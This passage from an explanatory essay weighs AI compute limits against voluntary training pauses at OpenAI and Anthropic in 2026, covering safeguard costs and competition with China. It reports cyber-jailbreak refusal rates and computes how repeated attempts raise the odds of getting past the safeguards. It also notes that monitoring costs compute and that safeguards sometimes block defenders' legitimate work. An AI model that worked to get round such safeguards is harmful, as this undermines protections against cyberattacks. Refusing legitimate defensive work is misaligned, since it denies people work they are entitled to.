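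Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the same rate applied to general systems, the limit of 10^27 would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years, to 10^25, to keep capability where it was. His plan initially requires developers only to report their computation once it reaches 10^25. Enforcing the lower limit would involve many more companies and much cheaper equipment, and he accepts that a limit on computation might eventually stop being useful.

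Aguirre's proposal also needs political agreement, at least between the United States and China, and a willingness to delay some benefits. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still worthwhile, because people can build more powerful systems later but may be unable to undo a disaster.

AI companies made smaller choices of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety requirements. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next leading model by at least six weeks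 and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

These pauses gave the companies time to improve safeguards but did not hold capability at a chosen level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 30% in six weeks, or a little over a tenth of the window in the worked example. Researchers can also keep working on algorithms while a training run is paused.

Safeguards cost money and need constant upkeep. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyberattack rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and bans some users,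 so the actual risk should be lower. OpenAI also warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of defenders.

People can also leave a safeguard switched off. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for contractor chats for eleven months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). A physical or mathematical limit on capability would have kept working during that time.

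Competition makes long pauses difficult. Dario Amodei, whose essay announced Anthropic's delay, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A company that stopped alone for half a year could lose its lead without making the world's best systems any less capable. Amodei wants laws that would require independent testing, limit recursive self-improvement and let regulators block training they consider too risky. American laws could make American companies wait together, but a pause longer than the gap with China would also require Chinese developers to stop.
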